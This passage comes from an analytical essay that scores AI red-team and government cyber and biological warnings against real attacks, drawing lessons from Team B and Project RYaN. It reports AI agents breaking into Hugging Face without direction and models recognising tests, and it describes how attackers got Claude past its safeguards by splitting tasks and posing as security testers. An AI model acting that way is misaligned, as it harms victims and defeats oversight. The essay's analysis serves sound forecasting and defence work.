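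The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints that group's mandate to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates suggested. Nobody asked whether the opposite case could be made. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, recalls asking CIA officials whether his group should act as judges or advocates. They told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate.

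Garthoff compared the group's report, which the CIA has since released, with what the Soviet Union later did. Whenever the group wrongly changed an official estimate, it made the threat look larger.

| Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviets would probably have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | They had 235 |
| Work on the SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile, would continue at speed | They deployed none |
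| The needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to limit Soviet nuclear forces | Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of military spending, and did not raise it for nine years |
| The threat might reach a peak as early as 1980 to 1983 | No attack came, and by 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was urging disarmament |

Team B's reasoning about submarines shows how worst-case thinking can become impossible to disprove. The Soviets had spent heavily on ways to find submarines without listening for them, but nobody had seen a working system. Team B found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Because the analysts took even the lack of a sighting as cause for alarm, nothing they could observe would have reassured them. The staff of the Navy's submarine program handled the same worry better, because they tested each method and dropped those that could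 not work.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied in a separate statement that choosing members this way was the point of the exercise, because it made sense to pick critics from the other side if the official view had been wrong in one direction for years. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. The CIA's official review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, supported much of the group's criticism of how analysts worked but called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic".

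This is a fair defence of inviting critics, but it does little to defend their predictions. Moynihan proposed judging each side by how well it predicted and explained events, and Team B did badly by that test. Pipes wrote that the official estimates after 1976 were better in every respect, but Garthoff found that even the lowest official forecast of Soviet long-range warheads was too high in every year from 1978 to 1985. Garthoff doubts that Team B had much direct influence on the official forecasts, so it may have shared the mood of the time more than it created it.

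An AI company or government that tells a unit to find the worst thing a model could do gives it a mandate much like Team B's. The unit's findings are useful as long as everyone remembers that it was asked for the worst case. Senator Gary Hart argued in 1978 that a worst-case analysis has real value, but that the main estimate should give the analysts' best judgement of what is likely to happen.

### A list that always found something

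In May 1981, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB head Yuri Andropov launched Project RYaN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet spies, and later East German ones, were to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses East German records to describe how the project worked.

The KGB's catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), grew to 292 signs. Some were sensible, such as movements of the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war, but others were not. According to the Nuclear Museum, KGB officers in London had to watch for changes in the price of blood, although Britain did not pay blood donors. Several signs, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, were steps the Soviet Union and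 its allies would themselves have taken before a war.

A list this long produces alarms even in peacetime. Suppose each of the 292 signs has a 1% chance of looking abnormal in a given month for some innocent reason, independently of the others. The spies would see about three abnormal signs in an average month, and only about one month in 19 would have none. Three signs mean little unless the analysts know how many to expect in an ordinary month. Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that the KGB had ranked or weighted its indicators, or had decided how many abnormal signs would indicate an attack.

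The reporting rules made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. The reports then alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. Andropov himself seems to have held a milder view. In July 1981, two months after he launched the project, he told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". The project gave his officers no good way to report this reluctance.

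RYaN also created jobs, as the KGB set aside 300 posts for a new RYaN division in 1984. The monthly reports continued until at least April 1989. The title of one from September 1987 referred to signs of a sudden nuclear attack, but the report covered NATO's elimination of nuclear missiles.

Historians disagree about how much danger this caused. The best-known claim is that RYaN led Moscow to fear that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, was cover for a real attack. Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time, and traces the supposed link to Gordievsky's recollections. The National Security Archive (2018) has published Soviet documents that support Gordievsky's description of the project and show that people at the top of the government worried about war. These findings are compatible, because Soviet leaders were afraid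 but it is much less certain that the list of indicators caused their fear.

An AI unit would make the equivalent mistake if it ran several hundred tests and reported only the worrying results. Officials would keep receiving bad news whether or not the models had become more dangerous. They need to know how many tests the unit ran, and how often the same tests would have given worrying results for an older model that proved harmless in use.

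### Why units also miss threats

Team B's main charge against the CIA was mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival thinks as you do. The group argued that American analysts saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they assumed that Soviet leaders built missiles only to deter an attack.

Mirror-imaging led American agencies to underestimate some Soviet forces and overestimate others. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to stop at 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States, yet it built 709. The analysts thought of Europe as a secondary theatre, and in 1963 they admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for aiming so much at it. They also expected the Soviet Union to build a large fleet of tanker aircraft to refuel its bombers on the way to America, because American planners would have wanted one, but it never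 did.

Team B made the mistake too. One of its arguments for treating the Backfire as a threat to the United States was that the American air force planned to send a comparable bomber, the FB-111, against the Soviet Union.

AI testers are at risk of this because they are usually skilled engineers who enjoy hard problems. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. They also argue that most testers study a model by itself and neglect the products, people and organizations around it. A team with these habits would tend to overrate sophisticated attacks that few criminals need and overlook simple ones that work.

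Secrecy lets such habits last. Colby objected to outsiders second-guessing his staff and offered an internal review of the CIA's record instead. According to an official of the advisory board, the review was so damning that Bush had to accept Team B. Pipes contrasted the CIA with NASA, which could not keep its mistakes secret after the Challenger shuttle exploded. But secrecy also protected his own group. Its report was still classified ten years later, so few people could compare its estimate of 500 bombers with the real number.

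Testers may also soften their findings when they depend on the organization they are examining for access. Anthropic says government testing of its models before release rests on "voluntary, mutually beneficial agreements". The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI's tests as independent, but adds that AISI works with developers to strengthen their safeguards. However, people in power sometimes object to reassuring findings. In 1969 the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to a passage in a draft estimate stating that the Soviets could not make themselves safe from American retaliation. The director of the CIA deleted it. The State Department's analysts, who did not work for either man, put it back as a dissent.

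Weak elicitation, by contrast, can only lower a test score. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its models could not break through realistic networks of about 50 computers on their own. With software tools that one of its researchers had built with academic partners, the models reproduced an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. A team without those tools would have reported that the models could not do this. The difference between what a model does in a basic test and what it can do with the best available help is called the elicitation gap.

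A test score is only a lower bound, and it may go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because attackers can spend months building better tools than the testers had. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that such supporting software is still a key factor in how much the best systems achieve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) adds another reason for caution, which is that models increasingly identify situations as possible tests.

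### What a company gains from a frightening result

An AI company has reasons both to overestimate and to underestimate its model's offensive capabilities. A finding that its model is the best hacker in the world is alarming, but it is also evidence to customers that the model is very capable. It may also encourage regulation that only large companies can afford to comply with. But if the model crosses a capability threshold, the company faces extra security costs and perhaps a delayed release.

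The best-known accusation came in October 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people to get rules that suited it. After Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign that used Claude the following month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that such companies were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released several open models.

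Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that start-ups were among the company's most important customers. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Supporters can add that Anthropic gave up sales when it held back Mythos Preview, and that British government tests confirmed the model was unusually good at hacking.

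The accusation is about motive, but a company with a selfish motive can still issue an accurate warning. It would be more damaging if companies regularly made more alarming claims about their models than outside tests supported. For Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI's results broadly agreed with the developers'. GPT-2, an early language model, is a better example for the critics. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 for fear of misuse, which brought the company a lot of publicity. It released the model that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Checking claims one at a time also misses bias in which findings a company chooses to publicize and when.

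The cost of crossing a threshold creates a different temptation, which is to change the threshold or what follows from it. Several companies revised their rules in 2025 and 2026:

- In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangers it tracks with thresholds. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it attached conditions to this.
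- In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with them. The standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.
- In September 2025 Google DeepMind went the other way and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a danger close to the one OpenAI had dropped.
- In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back more capable models unless it could put adequate safeguards in place first. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on, and that the science of testing often could not settle whether a model had crossed a line. It promised regular public reports on risk instead.

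There are good reasons for some of these changes, and a company that could never revise its rules would be stuck with its early mistakes. But a company learns how much a threshold will burden it just as a model approaches that threshold, which is when the company's judgement is least trustworthy. Outsiders should therefore score a company's warnings against the thresholds that were in place when it began testing the model.

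### Correcting the error

Independent testers are the obvious remedy, and Team B offers some evidence of where they help. The Senate committee found that the two technical groups exchanged ideas with the government's analysts and clearly made a constructive contribution. The discussions about Soviet objectives were far less productive, partly because the agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate generals, former officials and professors. Outside testers are therefore likely to be better at judging whether a model can take over a network than whether criminals will use it to do so. For harder questions like the second, the committee advised choosing reviewers with a broad range of views.

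A devil's advocate takes fewer resources. After the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, when its analysts had agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra to challenge the accepted view. Majumdar and colleagues explain that the popular version, in which a "tenth man" must disagree whenever nine others agree, is partly fiction. The real unit's advantage over Team B is that it argues against whatever view prevails, so it should push against complacency in some years and alarm in others. Its weakness is that it objects whether or not the accepted view is right, so an objection alone is not evidence that the view is wrong, and the leader still has to judge the argument. Israel was surprised again in October 2023 despite having the unit.

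Rotating staff through a unit may keep them from defending old positions, but Team B's report found flaws in the estimates that persisted even as the teams drafting them changed, which is a reason to expect little from rotation. New staff read the same files, learn from the same colleagues and report to the same officials. Rotation also reduces an AI unit's skill, which may widen the elicitation gap.

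Recording forecasts before results are known is the most promising remedy, because it does not require anyone to be unbiased. Before testing a model, the unit would write down how likely the model is to pass each test, when open models will catch up, and when attackers will first use the ability being tested. It would give these forecasts to an outsider and later publish all of them, including those for tests that found nothing. The unit could not then report only its successes or change the question after seeing the results.

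Such a record would also show a team's net bias. Garthoff cites a CIA review of forecasts, made from 1974 to 1986, of when new or modernized Soviet weapons would appear. The analysts had overestimated the threat for ten of the 17 systems and underestimated it for one. If errors in either direction had been equally likely, at least ten of the 11 errors would be overestimates only about once in 170 tries. The true odds are less extreme, because many of the forecasts relied on the same assumptions, but the split is still good evidence of a bias towards overstating the threat.

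An AI unit would need to track its forecasts of what models can do separately from its forecasts of what people do with them, since it could easily underestimate the first and exaggerate the second. It should also ask outside forecasters the same questions. If they and the unit err in the same direction, the cause is probably a surprising technology rather than the unit's budget or mandate. For a company's unit, the most telling comparison would be between its forecasts for the company's own models and those for competitors' models. So far AISI and most outside forecasters have underestimated how fast models would improve. Nobody has published enough dated forecasts of misuse to show whether the units tend to overestimate or underestimate it.

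## AI cyberattack warnings compared with what attackers did

Hacking is the only kind of AI misuse for which there are both dated warnings and a record of real attacks. A warning can correctly predict a kind of attack but get the date wrong. A forecast that criminals will use AI more is of little use to a hospital, because that was almost bound to happen. The hospital needs to know whether it must replace its old computers this year or can wait three years.

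### Warnings before the first big case

The earliest official warning considered here is NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024. The agency judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected this to increase the threat from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

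On 19 March 2025 Anthropic published the first results it presented as "strategic warning". They came mostly from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must find and exploit a flaw in practice software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the exercises in Cybench, a public set, within five attempts, compared with about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. On an easier set, written for high-school competitions, Claude had gone from solving less than a quarter to solving nearly all. Anthropic also wrote new exercises to make sure the answers were not in Claude's training data.

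Anthropic gave no date for an attack and named no likely attacker. It wrote that the models were still behind human experts and had not reached the level at which it would consider the risk to national security substantially higher. The most specific finding was that Claude needed tools added by Anthropic's researchers to get through a realistic network. In June, Anthropic reported that with such a toolkit, even models with no special training in hacking could carry out multistage attacks on dozens of computers.

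NCSC published its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. Its forecasts use a British government scale on which "almost certain" means a chance of at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80 to 90% and "unlikely" means 25 to 35%. The agency expected AI to improve attackers' existing methods and produce few new ones. It thought that only highly capable states would get the full benefit, while most other groups would adapt commercial or open models. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part. This warning was much better than Anthropic's in one respect, because readers could later judge some of its forecasts wrong.

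### The spying campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its own service. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published on 13 November, reports that a group had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

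The attackers had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The software broke each attack into small tasks that looked innocent, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes checking its findings and approving the next step. Claude sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work or secrets that were already public, so the attackers had to check its results.

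Anthropic's red team correctly anticipated how the attackers would use AI. They relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source hacking tools and added software that let Claude use them together, which is close to what the team had tested in the spring. Anthropic's assessment of the danger held up less well. Six months after it wrote that its models did not substantially raise the risk to national security, a group that it links to a foreign state was using newer models against government agencies. Anthropic said it had expected the models' cyber abilities to improve but that the speed stood out. Its tests had shown these abilities doubling in six months, so they had roughly doubled between the assessment and the campaign.

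A chemical company probably could have done little with the March post. Anthropic could do more because it controlled the accounts. Its monitoring eventually detected the attackers, and it spent ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts and telling victims. But in November Anthropic was still building prototypes of a system to detect autonomous attacks early. If that system counts as the defence, D was more than eight months and M − W was six months, so the usable lead time was below minus two months.

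NCSC's forecast was more accurate in this case. People were still taking part, as it had predicted, and the attackers seemed to be state-backed. However, they used a commercial product and free tools, which NCSC had expected mainly from groups with fewer resources. Its division between states and everyone else therefore already seemed doubtful. This account relies on Anthropic's own investigation, and Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude.

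### Warnings about the next model

After the campaign, developers and governments warned more often and about particular models. On 10 December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company would plan as though each new model could reach "High", the threshold below "Critical". A model is High if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The scores of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

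OpenAI did not say which model would reach the High level or when. It first treated a model as High two months later, when it applied the label to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as a precaution. The warning gave the company's own staff accurate and reasonably early notice, but it was late as notice of misuse, because the spying campaign three months earlier had already come close to meeting the second half of the definition with a competitor's model.

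OpenAI's description of the coming attacks was more useful than its timing. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI thought that models able to work alone for longer would enable brute-force attacks, which try a great many possibilities until one works. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* quotes the judgement that any defended environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily". Both points fit what British investigators found a year later.

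AISI estimated a doubling time for hacking tasks of eight months, and later 4.7 months. These were the most precise warnings of this period, but also the least directly related to real attacks. Both estimates proved too long. Even a perfect figure could not have predicted when an attack would happen without estimates of how soon criminals would get a model of that ability and how soon they would choose to use it.

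The next large step was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic reported in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, that Mythos Preview solved every Cybench exercise on the first attempt, so a test that had been hard 13 months earlier could no longer measure progress. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Within weeks Anthropic had used it to find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

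Another worry was that AI could write exploits as well as find flaws. A flaw is of little use to an attacker until somebody writes code that exploits it, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* notes that this step has always slowed attackers down. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into components of an attack and combine those components into a complete attack, and gives this as a main reason Anthropic restricted the model to selected defenders.

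Two broader warnings followed. In June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* told organizations that they had to act swiftly and said the change would be measured in months, not years. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, and it paused work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

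### What attackers did in autumn 2026

For some months the expected attacks did not seem to arrive. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September 2026 that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that even then, officials said exploitation had not risen along with the number of flaws.

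Three weeks later the agency had changed its account. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, dated a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The earlier statements may have been about newly discovered flaws, in which case the two accounts are compatible. But the rise may also have been under way when Horne forecast it, and the agency may have needed two months to recognize it. Victims report attacks late, and investigators then have to work out whether AI was involved.

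The attackers used what the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls agentic offensive frameworks, which let AI agents run hacking tools one after another. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The frameworks gave attackers no ability they could not have had before. They helped because they were fast, cheap, thorough and persistent. They were also noisy, so watchful defenders could detect them easily. The NCSC thought standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

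Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks disabled services, while others gave the attackers a foothold from which agents or people could continue. Martin writes that a framework called Artex was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

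Other reports suggest the same. Japan's privacy regulator received reports of 830 breaches by unauthorized access between 1 and 16 October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. The article links many of the breaches to AI, but a breach report seldom establishes which tools the intruder used, and one break-in at a shared supplier can produce many reports. Newsweek reported that on 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure in several parts of the world since at least October, which puts the warning about two months after the attacks it described.

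The frameworks are awkward for supporters of offensive testing because they were written for red teams. They were also widely available, so criminals did not need to steal them from a secret unit, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's code.

### Old models in the hands of attackers

Martin reports that the NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks to the frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to companies' closed models without permission. The agency did not mention the newest models as a cause.

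AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones gives a rough idea of how capable the attackers' models were. If the gap was seven months, the open models of mid-September 2026 were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of mid-February, nearly two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If it was four months, the other published figure, they would already have caught up with Mythos. The attackers' capabilities are even less certain because some resellers may have sold access to quite recent models.

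If the seven-month gap between leading models and open models of similar ability is about right, the winter 2025–26 tests best predicted the autumn attacks, and the tests of Mythos and Astra mostly concern attacks still to come. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so an open model of similar ability would arrive around June 2027. This estimate extrapolates from only one measured gap, but it gives defenders a date to plan for, which few of the official warnings did.

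### Lead times

The table below compares the date of each warning with the dates of the spying campaign and the wider rise in attacks, using mid-September as the date in both years. The last two columns give the usable lead time before the wider rise, assuming that an organization needs three months if it only has to install fixes and close exposed services, or 12 months if it has to replace old systems.

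| Warning | Months before the spying campaign | Months before the wider rise | Usable lead time, 3-month defence | Usable lead time, 12-month defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024: more and worse attacks within two years | 20 | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Anthropic, March 2025: rapid progress, still short of experts | 6 | 18 | 15 | 6 |
| NCSC, May 2025: more attacks on known flaws by 2027 | 4 | 16 | 13 | 4 |
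| Anthropic, November 2025: account of the spying campaign | Came after | 10 | 7 | −2 |
| OpenAI, December 2025: coming models may be High | Came after | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview | Came after | 5 | 2 | −7 |
| Five Eyes, June 2026: months, not years | Came after | 3 | 0 | −9 |
| OpenAI, August 2026: Astra may be Critical | Came after | 1 | −2 | −11 |
| NCSC, November 2026: rise in the coming months | Came after | −2 | −5 | −14 |

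Organizations that could defend themselves in three months had several chances to do so. Those that needed a year had to act on the warnings of May 2025 or earlier, which were the least alarming, because the urgent ones came too late for them. In March 2025, Anthropic was still saying that its models had not reached a worrying level.

The table favors the later warnings because it counts lead time for the Mythos and Astra notices before attacks that people probably carried out with other models. The lead times also depend heavily on which event counts as the first misuse. OpenAI's December notice was three months late for the spying campaign but nine months early for the wider rise.

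Anthropic's account of the spying campaign was probably the most useful warning on the list. It came from the company's threat intelligence team, which investigates real misuse, and described the combination of AI agents and ordinary tools that spread the following year. Anthropic pointed out that the method could spread quickly because it needed no special tools. The red team had published a similar combination five months earlier, in June, and a defender who acted on that result would have had 15 months before the wider rise instead of ten. But in June it was one laboratory result among many, and few defenders had a reason to pick it out until the attack in September.

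### How the British forecast did

NCSC's assessment of May 2025 is the only one of these warnings with enough separate forecasts to mark individually.

| NCSC's forecast to 2027 | Stated chance | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases attacks on systems that lack available fixes | At least 95% | Right, on the agency's own evidence |
| AI mostly improves existing methods | 80–90% | Right so far |
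| AI hacking tools reach more kinds of attacker | 80–90% | Right, and sooner than the focus on capable states suggested |
| The most important advance is in finding and exploiting software flaws | 80–90% | Right in laboratories, but most known attackers still rely on old weaknesses |
| Somebody develops fully automated advanced attacks | 25–35% | Arguably happened by July 2026 |

The last forecast, from NCSC, is the only one that clearly judged a danger unlikely. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network alone. The forecast was wrong if NCSC meant that the technology would not exist, but the known cases mostly support it if NCSC meant that criminals and spies would still need skilled people.

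Even on the harsher reading, one such failure is weak evidence of poor judgement. Events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. Readers would need many forecasts at that level to tell whether NCSC was badly calibrated, and this assessment has only one. NCSC also warned in the assessment that "technical surprise is likely".

The forecasts that came true were easier to get right. Almost all of them predicted an increase in something that had already begun, and the agency did not say how large the increase had to be, so a rise of either 2% or 200% would have made it right.

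Some of the newer forecasts have the same fault. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. They may already have been doing so when the forecast was published, given what Anthropic and Google had reported about state groups. The agency also forecasts that attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast is better because people can check it, provided that investigators establish what the malware did.

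### Early, late and misdirected warnings

The January 2024 forecast is the closest on the list to a warning that came too early. Its two-year period ended in January 2026, eight months before the rise that NCSC later reported. Incident counts only partly support the forecast, which looks right for the year to August 2025 but wrong for the following year. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* gives 204 nationally significant incidents for the first of those years, more than twice as many as the year before. Constantin reports only 80 for the second.

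But the counts do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, and the agency may have changed what it counts. The latest year ended on 31 August 2026, and the AI-assisted attacks began to rise in September. Constantin adds that most successful attacks that year used familiar methods. In large organizations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of real accounts.

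In mid-2026 Horne made a forecast that erred in the other direction. According to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, he expected hackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. Within months his agency described AI-assisted attacks on familiar weaknesses in several sectors. These attacks don't match the forecast exactly, because many of the systems may not have been old, but a manager who took 2028 as the deadline would have been unprepared for them.

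The warning about Mythos is the hardest to score. It implied that attackers would soon find and exploit unknown flaws in large numbers. Google caught one criminal who planned to use an AI-developed attack of this kind widely, but seven months after the announcement British officials had seen no general rise. There are at least three possible explanations: the danger may have been exaggerated, attackers may not yet have had a good enough model, or defenders may have fixed the flaws in time. M is therefore still unknown, and we can say only that M − W was at least seven months.

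Defenders fixed many software flaws in those months. Martin reports that, according to Horne, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. The NCSC had earlier urged organizations to prepare for such a "patch wave", according to The Record. These fixes are the best evidence that an offensive unit's results gave defenders usable time.

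It also creates work for everybody else. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was, and NCSC had noted in May 2025 that they often needed only days to exploit it. If an organization needs 1,000 fixes and promptly installs 95% of them, it still has 50 flaws that anyone can look up. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency now wants organizations to install fixes within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet.

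The laboratories and their government partners therefore predicted the direction of change correctly but usually expected it later than it came. They were less accurate about which threat would come first. Much of the attention in 2026 was on unknown flaws and the strongest models, while the attacks that NCSC could see used known weaknesses and models that were probably older. The advice is nearly the same for both threats, since fixing flaws quickly helps against each. But a government that spent its money on keeping Mythos away from criminals would have done little about the frameworks.

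### Records that would settle the comparison

For each attack, investigators would need to know when it began, which model the attackers used, how they got it, what software they ran it with, and how long a fix for the flaw had been available. They could then calculate the age of the attackers' capability, which is the time between a closed model first having the same ability and the attack. If most ages were seven months or more, a test of the newest model would be a good guide to the following year's attacks. If many were close to zero, attackers would be getting the newest models almost at once, and a warning on release day would be nearly useless.

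Nobody has published a record comparing AI cyberattack warnings with what attackers did. Each AI company can see how people use its own models. The NCSC sees damaged systems and the traces that frameworks leave, but these may not identify the model. Resellers' sales records and computers that police seize from attackers could fill some of these gaps.

Detected cases may also make attackers' models look older than they are. Suppose 100 attackers use old models noisily and another 100 use new models quietly. If investigators detect 90 of the noisy attacks and 20 of the quiet ones, 82% of the cases they know about will involve old models, though the true share is 50%. Martin notes that NCSC itself cautions that future frameworks may be designed more for stealth. To correct for this bias, investigators would have to search a random sample of networks whose owners have noticed nothing wrong.

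## AI biological weapons warnings without an attack to score them against

AI companies have warned about biological weapons since 2023, but there is no known biological attack in which AI helped the attacker.

The absence of an attack is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong, because biological attacks were already very rare. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), counts 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. The disasters that worry people most are rarer still. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic are 0.3% without AI that matches top virologists and 1.5% with it. The chance of three years without such an epidemic is 99.1% at the lower figure and 95.6% at the higher one. Someone who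 started out thinking the two figures equally likely to be right should still think the higher one 49% likely after three years without such an epidemic, and 47% likely after ten.

### The forecast of July 2023

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in causing biological harm need expert knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). Anthropic and outside specialists had spent six months studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. They found that the models of the time could do so for some steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". In the spoken version quoted in Center for AI Policy's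 *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he went from the missing pieces to "many more actors" being able to attack without stating that condition.

The next day Anthropic published an account of the tests. The specialists had first worked out which information was dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it and how accurate it had to be, since one alarming answer alone does little harm. They then questioned a version of the model without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to public use. In most areas it rarely gave expert-level answers, but larger models did better. Anthropic judged that the help to an attacker was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

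Anthropic kept the detailed findings secret and offered senators private briefings, so outsiders got the conclusion without most of the evidence. Amodei did explain why he expected fast progress. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the effective computing power used to train a model was growing by a factor of about six to 20 each year. But nobody knew how much of it a model would need to supply the missing biology.

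### Two studies in January 2024

RAND and OpenAI each tested whether AI helped people more than the internet alone did. In RAND's study, teams of three researchers played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan for one of four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI model from summer 2023, for 12 teams in all. Eight specialists in biology or security gave each plan two scores from 1 to 9, one for whether the biology would work and one for whether the operation would. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so good logistics could not make up for hopeless biology.

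In RAND's study, plans from teams with AI scored an average of 3.30, and plans from the other teams averaged 3.52. If AI had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have appeared by chance about 64% of the time. RAND concluded that current models could not help with planning a biological attack. However, its figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so AI could have improved the plans by three quarters of a point without the study detecting it. One of the two models also refused many questions, so the results partly reflect its safeguards.

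OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) presents its study as a first step towards a "tripwire", a test that would signal when a model could give people more access to dangerous information than the internet does. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people with at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used AI.

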